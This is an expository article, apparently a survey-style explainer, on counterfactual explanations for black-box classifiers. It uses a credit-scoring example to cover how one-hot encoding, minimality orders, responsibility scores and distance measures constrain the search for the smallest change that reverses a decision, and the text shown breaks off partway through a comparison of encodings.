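# Counterfactual explanations of black-box classifiers and the constraints on feature values

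## Classifiers, feature encodings and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision states how a person's data would have had to differ for the decision to be reversed. In the usual example, a bank's software refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used this example in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, where they proposed counterfactuals as a general way to explain automated decisions. Computer scientists have since developed many methods for finding such explanations.

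Income is an easy case because almost any nearby number is also a possible income. A credit score, however, may be encoded as a row of zeros and ones, and flipping one digit can produce a row that corresponds to no score. Anyone searching for small changes therefore has to decide which changes to allow.

### Classifiers, records and the product space

A classifier is a function that takes a record and returns a label, such as "approve" or "deny". The record lists one value for each of a fixed set of features, and a feature's domain is the set of values it can take. *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020) illustrates these terms with a textbook classifier that decides whether the weather suits a game of tennis. Its features are outlook (sunny, overcast or rain), humidity (high or normal) and wind (strong or weak). The record (sunny, normal,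 weak) has the label "yes".

The product space contains every combination of values from the domains, which here makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 records. All twelve happen to be believable days, but a product space can also contain records whose values don't go together. Bertossi also describes people by five classes of weight, four of age, two of marital status and four of education. This gives 160 records, one of which is a married child with the highest level of education.

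The product space is also far larger than any data set. Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, consider a sample of 10,000 records with 30 features of ten values each, which allows 10³⁰ possible records. Their bound implies that a record drawn at random from the product space has at most about a 3 in 10²⁴ chance of differing from some record in the sample in only one feature. Real applicants are not random draws, so the odds in practice are better. Still, a search for small changes will mostly have to try records that are not in the data.

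Testing counterfactuals requires only black-box access, which is the ability to submit records and read the outputs without seeing inside the classifier. The classifier can be a short decision tree or a large neural network. In the tennis example, someone submits (sunny, normal, weak) and gets "yes", then submits (sunny, high, weak) and gets "no", so the humidity evidently mattered to the first answer.

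Replacing "normal" with "high" is an intervention, a hypothetical change to one or more feature values in a record. The original record is e, and its label L(e) is 1 if unwelcome and 0 if welcome. An intervention turns e into a record e′, which is a counterfactual if L(e) = 1 and L(e′) = 0. A proposed counterfactual is valid if its label actually changes, which anyone with black-box access can check by submitting it to the classifier.

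### From a credit score to a decision

The running example is a homeowner who applies for a home equity line of credit, a loan facility secured on the house. The example uses data that FICO, an American credit-scoring company, released for a public challenge in 2018. The data cover 10,459 applicants, with 23 features each, and record whether the applicant later fell more than 90 days behind on a payment. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) describes one feature, ExternalRiskEstimate, as "credit score–like", and higher values go with lower risk.

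Our applicant has a score of 65. An encoding translates a record's original values, such as this score, into the numbers that the classifier takes as input. The encoding has two stages.

Bucketization replaces the score with the interval, or bucket, that contains it. The five intervals are [0,64), [64,71), [71,76), [76,81) and [81,∞), so the applicant's score of 65 falls into [64,71). One-hot encoding then represents the intervals by five binary columns, exactly one of which is 1, and the score becomes the vector (0,1,0,0,0). The example is from *An ASP-Based Approach to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020), which prints the vector with an unnecessary sixth entry.

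The intervals come from *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), an entry in the FICO challenge whose model gives each interval its own number of points. A score below 64 adds 1.799 points to the estimated risk of default, a score from 64 to 70 adds 1.017, and a score of 81 or more subtracts 1.094. The model multiplies each column of zeros and ones by its points and adds the results, so a score encoded as (0,1,0,0,0) contributes 1.017. This encoding lets risk fall by a different amount from one interval to the next as the score rises, whereas a single weight on the raw score would make risk change linearly.

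Bertossi and colleagues rebuilt this model, and their version shows the remaining steps to a decision. The 23 features become 165 binary columns. (The risk score takes up eight of them because the data use the codes −7, −8 and −9 for missing, outdated or inapplicable information; the running example leaves these codes out.) The model sorts the columns into ten groups of related features and computes a risk between 0 and 1 for each group. It then combines the ten risks, using weights, into a final risk, and denies the applicant if that is above 0.5. For one applicant with a score of 61, the score alone gives a risk of 0.83 and the whole record gives 0.61, so the classifier labels the applicant high-risk. Suppose that the applicant with a score of 65 also has a final risk above 0.5 and the bank denies the application.

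### Counterfactuals and lists of important features

A counterfactual explanation for this applicant might read, "Your risk score was 65. If it had been 81 and everything else had been the same, the bank would have approved the application." A more familiar kind of explanation ranks the features by how much each contributed to the result, but the highest-ranked feature is not necessarily the one to change.

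The applicant with a risk score of 61 is a counterexample. The ranking method of Chen and colleagues selects the two groups of features that add most to the final risk, then the features that add most within each group. For this applicant, it ranks two features about late payments first: the percentage of accounts that were never delinquent, and the worst delinquency in the past twelve months. Bertossi and colleagues found that changing either one does not reverse the decision. Raising the risk score from 61 to 81 does, although it ranks third.

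The discrepancy arises because the ranking uses only the weights of the intervals that contain the applicant's current values. Changing a feature with a large weight helps little if the neighboring intervals have weights nearly as large, as they do for the two delinquency features. For the risk score, by contrast, the weight in the rebuilt model drops from 2.99 in the lowest interval to 0 in the highest.

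The pattern holds beyond this one applicant. Among the 1,020 people in the test data whom the classifier marked as high-risk, the ranking never put the risk score first. Bertossi and colleagues also computed a responsibility score, which measures how far changing a feature's value would flip the label. The score is lower when more of the other values must change too. By that measure, the risk score was the second most common top feature. They acknowledge that part of the gap is an artifact of ranking by group before ranking by feature. A different ordering rule would narrow the gap, but no ordering would show which new value is enough to change the label.

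Each counterfactual describes only one way to reach the other label. Wachter and colleagues use race as an example. If a counterfactual changes a person's race, and it is a smallest change in their sense, then the decision about that person depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part, because another counterfactual might change it. This is one reason to give people several counterfactuals. Another is that a person who gets only one may be unable to make the change it describes.

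### Origins of the idea

The idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause goes back at least to David Hume in the eighteenth century. The philosopher David Lewis formalized it in 1973 using the closest possible world, the world most like ours in which some stated fact is different. Computer scientists mostly know the version in Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005), a theory of actual causality, which concerns what caused one particular event.

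Halpern and Pearl describe a situation with variables and equations. In their simplest example, a forest fire breaks out if lightning strikes or someone drops a lit match. Intervening on the lightning means setting it to "none" and discarding the equation that normally determines it, while keeping the other equations. The fire then depends only on the match.

Roughly, an event is an actual cause of an effect if both happened and changing the event would have prevented the effect. The test allows other variables to be held at chosen values, provided that this does not interfere with how the cause produced the effect. For example, suppose two arsonists each drop a lit match, and either match alone would have burned the forest. Removing one match would not prevent the fire, but if the second match is held unlit, the fire depends on the first. A cause must also be minimal, so "lighting a match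 and sneezing" is not the cause of a fire, because the sneeze contributes nothing. Minimality also applies to counterfactual explanations, which involve searching for a smallest change.

Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, applied a closely related idea to machine learning. They wanted to explain why a classifier had marked a web page as unfit for advertising when it used tens of thousands of features or more, one for each word. Scores for every word would be too many to read and wouldn't show which combination of words led to the decision. They defined an explanation as a set of words such that deleting all of them from the page changes its class, while deleting only some of them does not. One page was labeled "adult" because of six words, including "welcome". Adult sites often greet visitors with a notice about age, which explained a word that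 had at first looked like a mistake.

Deleting words from a document is a very safe intervention, because the result is still a document and its encoding still makes sense, with zeros where the words used to be. Wachter and colleagues gave up this safety so that they could offer explanations for any kind of data. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better one next time. None of this requires the company to disclose how its classifier works. Under their definition, an explanation gives the values that would have produced the other result if "all other variables had remained constant". This keeps the intervention of Halpern and Pearl but omits the equations, so changing one feature has no effect on the rest of the record.

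Wachter and colleagues ran into trouble with encodings in their first experiments. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race, with race coded as 0 or 1, and then searched for the nearest record with an average predicted grade. The search returned records with race values of 0.3 or −0.4. They then ran the search separately with race fixed at 0 and at 1, and kept the closer result. This is manageable for one binary feature but much less so for 165 columns.

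### Four questions about a proposed change

A valid counterfactual can be a poor explanation even when it is the record of a real person. In an example from Bertossi and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to a customer named Alice. Its files contain one customer who got a loan and whose data match hers exactly except for a birthplace in Luxembourg. "You should have been born in Luxembourg" is therefore a valid counterfactual, but it is a bad explanation because nearly everyone else who matches Alice in all but birthplace was also refused a loan.

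Researchers have put four further questions to a proposed change:

- Is it coherent, in that the altered encoded record describes some possible original record?
- Is it actionable, in that the person concerned could make the change from their present position?
- Is it plausible, in that the altered record resembles those found in the population?
- Is it causally feasible, in that the change includes its effects on other features?

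An intervention that satisfies every constraint in force, whichever of these a given method imposes, is admissible.

*Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) introduced this sense of "coherent" to describe counterfactuals that map back into the form of the original data. The vector (0,1,0,1,0) is not coherent because it places one risk score in both [64,71) and [76,81). Coherence depends only on the altered record, so this vector would be incoherent for any applicant.

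Actionability depends on whether a person can get from the old record to the new one. An age of 40 is a valid value, but a 39-year-old can reach it only by waiting, and a 41-year-old can never reach it again. In Bertossi's example, a loan applicant could give up some credit cards but could not become younger, although either change would lead to a record that might well belong to someone.

The two tests give different results for the applicant with a score of 65. Raising the score to 81 changes the encoding from (0,1,0,0,0) to (0,0,0,0,1), which is coherent. But people can't directly set their own credit scores, and *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019), which uses the same credit data, lists ExternalRiskEstimate among the features that a person is not free to change.

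## How the smallest change is defined

Raising the applicant's risk score from 65 to 81 changes only one of 23 features, but it skips two whole intervals. Whether this is a small change depends on whether one counts the changed features or measures how far they move.

### Counting the changed features

Bertossi defines an intervention as a set of pairs, each consisting of a feature and a new value for it. No feature appears twice, and every new value differs from the original one. For our applicant, the intervention is {(risk score, 81)}. An intervention is counterfactual if it flips the label.

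Finding the smallest counterfactual intervention requires an order on interventions, and Bertossi considers two:

- **By count:** an intervention is smaller than another if it changes fewer features.
- **By set inclusion:** an intervention is smaller than another if the other changes all the same features and at least one more.

A counterfactual intervention is minimal under an order if no other is smaller. It is minimal by count if no change to fewer features flips the label, and minimal by set inclusion if no change to only some of the same features flips it. Under set inclusion, an intervention on income and one on age are not comparable, so both can be minimal.

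Bertossi illustrates this with three binary features, F₁, F₂ and F₃, and the record (0,1,1), which has label 1. The table shows all eight records and their labels under two classifiers, here called A and B.

| Record | Features changed | Label from A | Label from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1,1) | none | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1,1) | F₁ | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0,1) | F₂ | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1,0) | F₃ | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0,1) | F₁, F₂ | 0 | 1 |
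| (1,1,0) | F₁, F₃ | 1 | 0 |
| (0,0,0) | F₂, F₃ | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0,0) | F₁, F₂, F₃ | 1 | 0 |

Classifier A assigns the label 0 to three altered records. One changes only F₂, and the other two each change F₂ and one unnecessary feature. The record that changes only F₂, (0,0,1), is therefore the best counterfactual under both orders. Changing all three features returns the label to 1, so an extra change can undo a successful one.

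The two orders give different results for classifier B. Changing F₂ alone still flips the label, and it is the only minimal intervention by count. Changing F₁ and F₃ together also flips the label, while changing either one alone does not, so this pair is minimal by set inclusion but not by count. Changing all three features flips the label too, but it is not minimal under either order.

An intervention with the fewest changes is also minimal by set inclusion, because a successful intervention that changed only some of its features would have fewer changes still. Minimality by count is the stricter requirement, and Bertossi reserves the term "best explanations" for the interventions that meet it. The looser requirement has the advantage of keeping alternatives. If F₂ is a person's birthplace, they cannot change it, but they may be able to change F₁ and F₃. Martens and Provost's explanations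 for web pages were also minimal by set inclusion.

Neither order depends on the new values, so a rise in income from £30,000 to £45,000 counts as the same size of change as a rise to £4 million. Bertossi's formal definition of an explanation includes only the original values that have to change, but Bertossi also uses "explanation" for the altered record, which contains the new values.

Omitting a feature's new value from an explanation matters when the feature has more than two values. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that suggests an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favorite activity. On a freezing day, it suggests the cinema if the friend likes reading or climbing, but the mountains if she likes skiing. Suppose she likes reading. An explanation that the suggestion depends on this does not specify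 which other hobby would change it. Amgoud and Cooper criticize two earlier methods for this reason, and call explanations that guarantee only that some change exists "of no use to a human user". Binary features avoid the problem because each has only one other value.

### Measuring the size of a change

In the same example, the classifier suggests the beach on a hot day to a friend who likes climbing. Changing the weather to either "mild" or "freezing" would change the suggestion, and the two changes are equally small if we count the features changed. If we instead use a distance under which "mild" is closer to "hot" than "freezing" is, only "mild" is a smallest change.

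The measure that Wachter and colleagues proposed is meant for numerical features. They look for the altered record x′ that minimizes

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original record. The function f is the classifier, which here returns a number such as a predicted risk instead of a label, and y′ is the number that the person would like to get. The first term is therefore a penalty for missing the target, and it is zero if x′ gets exactly the desired output. The second term, d(x, x′), is the distance between the two records.

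The factor λ sets how much missing the target counts relative to distance from the original record. If λ is small, the minimum may be a record that is close to the original but misses the target. As λ grows, the choice narrows to records whose outputs are near the target, and the minimum is the closest of these to the original. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solve for x′ repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target.

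A counterfactual that only comes close to the target score may not change a decision that depends on a threshold. Some changes meant to bring a woman's predicted risk of diabetes to 0.5 resulted in a risk of 0.51. A bank that denies every application with a risk above 0.5 would still deny one with a risk of 0.51, so the altered record would not be a valid counterfactual.

The distance adds up the changes in all features, after dividing each by a typical deviation for that feature:

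d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here k runs over the features, and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median of the absolute differences between each person's value and the feature's median in the data. If the median income is £35,000 and half of all people are within £10,000 of it, the median absolute deviation is £10,000, and a raise of £5,000 adds 0.5 to the distance.

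Dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation makes features with different units comparable. It also makes a given change count for less in a feature that varies widely between people. Wachter and colleagues preferred the median absolute deviation to the more common standard deviation because a few extreme values hardly affect it. A handful of billionaires in the data could inflate the standard deviation of income so much that any ordinary raise would look tiny. However, the median absolute deviation is zero whenever more than half of the people share one value, which is common in one-hot columns, and the formula then divides by zero.

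The distance uses absolute rather than squared differences to keep the number of changed features low. Suppose two features have the same effect on the output per unit of change, and reaching the desired output takes two units in total. With squared differences, moving one feature by two units gives a distance of 4, while moving each by one unit gives only 2, so the smallest change is spread over both features. With absolute differences, both options give a distance of 2, and if one feature has even a slightly larger effect, the smallest change moves only that feature.

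Their experiment with law students shows how much the choice matters. One student had a grade average of 2.7, an entrance exam score of 18.3 and a below-average predicted grade. The search looked for the nearest record with an average prediction, with race restricted to its two real values, under three distances:

| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Original record | 2.7 | 18.3 |
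| Squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by the standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by the median absolute deviation | 2.7 | 34.9 |

Without scaling, a one-point change in grade average counts as much as a one-point change in exam score, although grade averages span a much narrower range. The search therefore changed mostly the grade average and arrived at an impossible value. Scaling fixed this, and using absolute differences left the grade average unchanged. All three cases used the same classifier and the same student.

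Absolute differences favor few changes but do not guarantee the fewest. Consider a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and has five credit cards. Suppose that the median absolute deviations are £10,000 for income and two for cards, and that the bank would approve the loan after either of these changes:

- The applicant's income rises to £45,000.
- The applicant's income rises to £32,000 and they give up one card.

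The raise to £45,000 is smaller by count, because it changes one feature instead of two. The combined change is smaller by distance, at 2,000/10,000 + 1/2 = 0.7, compared with 15,000/10,000 = 1.5 for the raise to £45,000.

Set inclusion gives the same ranking as counting here, because Bertossi's order compares only which features change. A raise to £32,000 may well be insufficient unless the applicant also gives up a card, in which case both parts of the combined change are needed. The combined change is still not minimal, because some change to income alone would flip the label, and the order ignores how large that change has to be.

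A one-feature explanation is easier to understand, but the applicant would probably find the combined change easier to make. A short distance does not always mean an easy change, because the scaling reflects how much people differ from one another rather than how easily one person can change. Age varies widely in most populations, for example, so ten years may count as a modest distance. Wachter and colleagues call their distance a sensible first choice that should be adapted to the person and the task.

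Amgoud and Cooper proved that, in principle, methods based on set inclusion, count or distance all discard the changes that fail to flip the label, rank the rest, and return the top of the ranking.

### From smallest changes to responsibility scores

A minimal change typically involves several features at once. Bertossi's responsibility score, x-Resp, measures how much each feature matters. A feature's score is 1/m, where m is the smallest number of features changed by any counterfactual intervention that changes that feature and is minimal by set inclusion. If no such intervention exists, the score is 0.

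Under classifier B in the table above, changing F₂ alone flips the label, so F₂ scores 1. F₁ and F₃ flip it only when changed together, so each scores 1/2. The formula adapts a measure that Chockler and Halpern introduced in 2004 for actual causes. In the two-arsonist case, each match has a responsibility of 1/2.

Under classifier A, F₂ again scores 1, while F₁ and F₃ score 0. Changing F₁ and F₂ together can turn the label to 0, but this intervention is not minimal, because changing F₂ alone is enough. *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (Bertossi, 2020) mistakenly gives F₁ a score of 1/2 for the same table, treating F₂ as its necessary companion. The paper's definition requires that changing the companion alone leaves the label at 1, but changing F₂ alone turns it to 0.

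The features with the highest x-Resp score are always those in an intervention with the fewest changes, so finding all such interventions also identifies the most responsible features.

However, x-Resp can be misleading for features with many values. If only one of a feature's 100 possible values flips the label, the feature still scores 1, the same as if all 99 alternatives flipped it. A birthplace in Luxembourg could therefore be scored as fully responsible for the refusal of Alice's loan.

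Bertossi and colleagues corrected for this by averaging over the values. Their COUNTER score keeps all other features fixed, draws a value for feature F at random, and compares the average label with the original one:

COUNTER(e, F) = L(e) − E[L(e′)]

Here e′ is the record with the random value, and E is the average over the draws. Since L(e) is 1 for an unwelcome decision, the score is the probability that a random value of F reverses it. If all 100 values are equally likely, the feature in the last example scores 0.01 instead of 1. If each value is instead drawn as often as it occurs in the data, birthplace scores low for Alice because few customers come from Luxembourg. Drawing values this way ignores correlations between features, so the average may include records that hardly ever occur.

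COUNTER is zero for any feature that cannot flip the label alone, which would make F₁ and F₃ look irrelevant under classifier B. The full score, Resp, therefore allows other features to change first. Call the set of these companions Γ. Their new values must leave the label at 1, so that the feature itself makes the difference. If e′ is the record after the companions have changed, and e″ is the same record with a random value for F, then

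Resp = (L(e′) − E[L(e″)]) / (1 + |Γ|)

The search starts with no companions, where Resp equals COUNTER. If that score is zero, the search adds companions until some choice of new values for them gives a score above zero, then keeps the highest score for that number of companions. Bertossi and colleagues report that COUNTER is usually above zero in practice, so the search ends at the first step.

Averaging solves only part of the problem. In one of Bertossi's examples, feature F₁ has two values, 0 and 1, and feature F₂ has many, say 100. The original record is (0, a₁), and every record has the label 1 except (1, a₁₀₀). Both features must change to change the label, so x-Resp gives each 1/2, even though 98 of the 99 other values of F₂ leave the label at 1 whatever the value of F₁.

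If all values are equally likely, Resp scores F₂ by first setting F₁ to 1. A random value of F₂ then flips the label with probability 1/100, and dividing by 2 gives 1/200. To score F₁, Resp first sets F₂ to the most favorable value, a₁₀₀. A random value of F₁ then flips the label with probability 1/2, and dividing by 2 gives 1/4. The score of F₁ would still be 1/4 if F₂ had a million values, because Resp averages over the values of the feature it scores but uses the most favorable values for the companions. A feature can therefore get a high score from a rare combination of values.

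### How hard it is to find the smallest change

Bertossi proved that for at least one fast classifier, deciding whether an x-Resp score exceeds a given threshold is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no algorithm finds solutions in polynomial time in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

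The proof translates a problem about databases into one about classifiers. It starts with a database and a yes/no query whose answer is "yes". Each row of the database becomes a binary feature, which is 1 if the row is present and 0 if it has been deleted. The classifier returns 1 as long as the answer to the query remains "yes". Explaining the label 1 then means finding rows whose deletion would change the answer, and the x-Resp score of a feature equals the responsibility of the corresponding row. Bertossi and Salimi showed in 2017 that, for some queries, deciding whether this responsibility exceeds a threshold is NP-complete.

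The theorem measures the size of the problem by the length of the record plus the number of possible records. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because n binary features give 2ⁿ possible records, and trying them all would take time polynomial in that number. The proof supports the result if size means the number of features.

Finding the minimum number of feature changes that alter the label is hard for some classifiers but not all. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) establishes the problem's complexity for several kinds of classifier with binary features. For a perceptron, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, the problem takes polynomial time. Each flip moves the sum by a fixed amount, so one can start with the flips that move it furthest toward the threshold and stop when it crosses. The problem also takes polynomial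 time for decision trees, because one can count the changes needed to follow each branch that ends in the other label and choose the branch that needs the fewest. For neural networks with several layers, the problem is NP-complete.

These results also apply to the highest x-Resp score, which is 1 divided by the minimum number of changes. The highest score is therefore easy to compute for perceptrons and decision trees.

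Even a nearly smallest change is hard to find in the worst case. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, studied a version of Wachter and colleagues' objective for binary features. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the optimum. This holds for neural networks with a single hidden layer, sums of decision trees, and classifiers that label a record by its nearest neighbors. The question is largely open for continuous features.

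Black-box access adds a difficulty that does not depend on whether P = NP. If a classifier gives the label 0 to only one of 2ⁿ records, someone who can only submit records may have to try nearly all of them to find it. Likewise, proving that at least four features must change requires ruling out every change to three or fewer, unless one knows something about how the classifier works.

In loan decisions, it is easy to find a valid counterfactual, because every approved customer is one for every rejected customer. These counterfactuals are usually distant, so the difficulty is finding one that requires only a small change. If the smallest change involves only a few features, a computer can find it by trying every possibility. The credit data has 23 features and 165 columns. If each column stands for one value, there are 142 ways to change one feature, fewer than 10,000 ways to change two,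 and at most about 417,000 ways to change three. A computer can run a small classifier on all of these, but the number grows steeply with each further feature.

For many applications, Artelt and colleagues suggest looking for a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of the best one. They note that common search methods often return a counterfactual that is not optimal, and that people still find such explanations useful. They conclude that some types of classifier may be unsuitable for applications that require the true minimum.

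## One-hot encoding and coherent feature vectors

A search over one, two or three features at a time treats the risk score as a single feature. But the classifier takes 165 columns as input, and flipping just one of them always produces a record that no applicant could have.

### The exactly-one rule

The columns for a feature with N possible values are coherent if each contains 0 or 1 and together they sum to 1. Vo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations*, bucketize numerical features and then define the coherent vectors for a feature with c values as

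{z ∈ {0,1}ᶜ : z₁ + z₂ + … + z_c = 1}

Both conditions are necessary. The vector (0,1,0,1,0) contains only zeros and ones but sums to 2. The vector (0, 0.6, 0, 0, 0.4) sums to 1 but puts the applicant 60% in one interval and 40% in another. (Some search methods pass through such fractions and round them at the end.)

Five binary columns can form 2⁵ = 32 vectors. The rule allows the five with a single 1 and excludes the other 27, of which one has no 1s and 26 have two or more. The credit data's 165 columns can form about 5 × 10⁴⁹ vectors. The number of coherent ones is the product of the sizes of the 23 groups, which is largest when each group has seven or eight columns. Even then, only about one vector in 10³⁰ is coherent.

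One way to enforce the rule is to ban every pair of 1s. Bertossi gives the example of a constraint that forbids a 1 in both the second and the fourth column. Five columns make ten pairs, so this takes ten constraints. These still allow six vectors: the five valid ones and (0,0,0,0,0), which places the score in no interval. An eleventh constraint, that at least one column is 1, excludes the all-zero vector.

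The all-zero vector is a serious problem because it can rank above valid counterfactuals. In the credit model that Bertossi and colleagues rebuilt, it adds 0 to the risk, the same as the highest score interval. Changing the applicant's only 1 to 0 therefore lowers the risk as much as raising the score to 81, but changes one column instead of two. A search that minimizes column changes would choose the all-zero vector, which leaves the applicant with no score.

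*Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (2024) applies the same logic to explanations that describe a set of records instead of one. For a feature with N categories, a rule may name the one category that a person must have, or up to N − 1 categories that they must not have. It cannot require two categories at once or exclude all N, because nobody could satisfy such a rule.

The rule that exactly one of a feature's one-hot columns equals 1 is the same for every applicant. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, count it among the constraints that practitioners can find in a data dictionary, the document that lists a data set's features and codes. Someone with only black-box access to the columns needs that document, because the classifier returns a prediction whether or not a vector is coherent.

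Early software sometimes avoided the problem by leaving features out. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) reports that one open-source tool for logistic regression converted categorical features to binary where it could and dropped the more complicated ones.

### Why a single flip is never enough

The applicant with a score of 65 has the vector (0,1,0,0,0). Changing any of the four zeros to 1 produces a second 1, and changing the 1 to 0 leaves none. All five single flips are therefore incoherent, and the same is true for any number of columns.

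Moving to another interval takes exactly two flips, one to switch off the old column and one to switch on the new one. Of the ten ways to flip two columns, four do this. The other six switch on two more columns, leaving three 1s. Kothari and colleagues state the rule in terms of changes, so that if "married" goes from 0 to 1, "single" must go from 1 to 0.

A search that changes one column at a time must therefore either pass through incoherent vectors or get stuck. Bertossi's method replaces one value per step, so it would have no valid first step if each column counted as a feature and the exactly-one rule applied after every step. *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) avoids this by choosing the values of all of a feature's columns together.

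Treating columns as features also distorts the responsibility score. Suppose raising the risk score to 81 would reverse the decision. As a single feature, the risk score has an x-Resp of 1. If a method counts columns and considers only coherent changes, two columns must change together, so each scores 1/2. A yes/no feature stored in one column could still score 1, although it matters no more to the decision than the risk score does.

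### Distances between encoded records

A change of category also counts double when a method sums absolute differences across columns. The columns for the old and new categories each change by 1, so the distance is 2. The Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences, is √2, or about 1.41.

These distances are the same for any two categories, which is a good reason to use one-hot encoding for categories without an order. The alternative is to number them. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) gives the example of a gender feature coded as 0 for male, 1 for female and 2 for non-binary. If a method treats these codes as quantities, non-binary is twice as far from male as female is, and 0.5 is halfway between male and female. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) uses integer codes and allows fractions while it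 searches for the classifier's decision boundary. It then usually discards any result that changes the person's categories.

Equal distances are less suitable for the risk score. The interval [71,76) is next to the applicant's own and [81,∞) is three steps away, but both are at distance 2 from it.

Distances for categorical features also have to be comparable with those for numerical features. *DASH* (2026), a search method for neural networks, keeps one-hot groups coherent and scales numerical features to run from 0 to 1, but it measures distance in the encoded columns. With absolute differences, a change of occupation then adds 2 to the distance, while going from the shortest working week in the data to the longest adds only 1. This strongly favors large changes to numerical features over any change of category. Changing a yes/no feature adds 1 if it is stored in one column and 2 if it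 is stored in two.

Wachter and colleagues' distance fails on one-hot columns because it divides by the median absolute deviation, which is zero when most people share a value. Most people nearly always share a value in a column of zeros and ones, whether the category is rare or common. *Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models* (2022) and Russell both note that the median absolute deviation is always zero for binary features. This is arguable only for an exact 50/50 split, where the median is ambiguous.

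Russell replaces the median absolute deviation of a binary column with its standard deviation times a constant. The constant should be about 0.67, which converts a standard deviation into a median absolute deviation for normally distributed data. The paper's formula gives this value, but the text prints its reciprocal, 1.48. Russell counts a move between categories only in the column for the category that the person enters, so the move no longer counts twice. With a constant of 0.67, entering a category that 20% of people belong to adds about 3.7 to the distance, and entering one that 1% belong to adds about 15.

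This penalizes changes to rare categories more heavily, which may or may not be desirable. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) argues that how common a category is is a poor indicator of how hard it is to reach. For example, a new degree takes years to earn even if many people already have one.

Other ways of weighting columns by their spread can fail for a similar reason. *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering* (Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim, 2026) explains why an algorithm assigned a record to one group of similar records and not another. The weights are larger for columns that vary little within a group, and a one-hot column may not vary within a group at all. In five data sets with binary or one-hot columns, nearly all the weight went to one or a few of those columns, so the groups reflected hardly anything else.

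### Measuring distance by original feature

The usual remedy is to compare the original features instead of the one-hot columns. The 2019 DiCE paper on diverse explanations gives each categorical feature a distance of 0 if its value stays the same and 1 if it changes, and uses the median absolute deviation only for numerical features. Its evaluation reports the two kinds of distance separately, so a change of occupation does not have to be converted into an equivalent change in income.

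Finding the single smallest change does require settling this, and the common formulas give very different results. Gower's distance, which *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* describes as a common choice for mixed data, divides each numerical change by the feature's range, counts each change of category as 1, and averages over all features. *MCCE* (2021) uses it alongside a count of the changed features. Under this distance, a change of occupation counts as much as moving one numerical feature across its whole range.

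Tabei (2026), in *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets*, combines two averages with equal weight:

d = ½ · √(mean of (change / MAD)² over numerical features) + ½ · (share of categorical features that change)

For a record with four categorical and four numerical features, changing the occupation adds ½ × ¼ = 0.125 to the distance. Moving one numerical feature by one median absolute deviation, with the others unchanged, adds ½ × √¼ = 0.25. Changing the occupation therefore adds as much as moving a numerical feature by half its median absolute deviation, which is a small step. With sixteen categorical features instead of four, the same change of occupation would add a quarter as much.

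The choice of formula affects which features a counterfactual changes. *Enhancing Counterfactual Explanation Search with Diffusion Distance and Directional Coherence* (2024) observes that a search that favors changing categories more strongly can flip the label with smaller changes to the numerical features. In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) let the user set a cost for each feature. Their method enforces the exactly-one rule for each categorical feature and then adds up the costs feature by feature.

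A distance of 0 or 1 still treats all changes within a feature as equal, so moving from nurse to doctor counts the same as moving from nurse to pilot. *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models* (2021) instead trains a model to place categories in a numerical space and measures distances there. This can pick up relationships between categories, but categories that look similar in the data are not necessarily easy to move between. Vo and colleagues' method learns how likely each feature is to change, and then which category it should take, without using a distance.

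### Encodings with other rules

The rule that exactly one entry must be 1 applies only to full one-hot encoding. The table shows the coherent vectors under four encodings. The first three each represent the five intervals of the risk score, and the last represents a feature that can have up to five values at once.

| Encoding | Columns | Condition | Coherent vectors | Columns that differ between two coherent vectors |
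|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 5 | exactly one 1 | 5 of 32 | 2 |
| One-hot without a reference column | 4 | at most one 1 | 5 of 16 | 1 or 2 |
| Thermometer | 4 | no 1 after a 0 | 5 of 16 | 1 to 4 |
| Several values allowed | 5 | none | 32 of 32 | 1 to 5 |

**Reference column.** Statisticians often drop one column, because the other four already determine it. If [0,64) is the reference category, a score below 64 becomes (0,0,0,0) and a score of 65 becomes (1,0,0,0). The coherent set is

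{(0,0,0,0), (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0), (0,0,0,1)}

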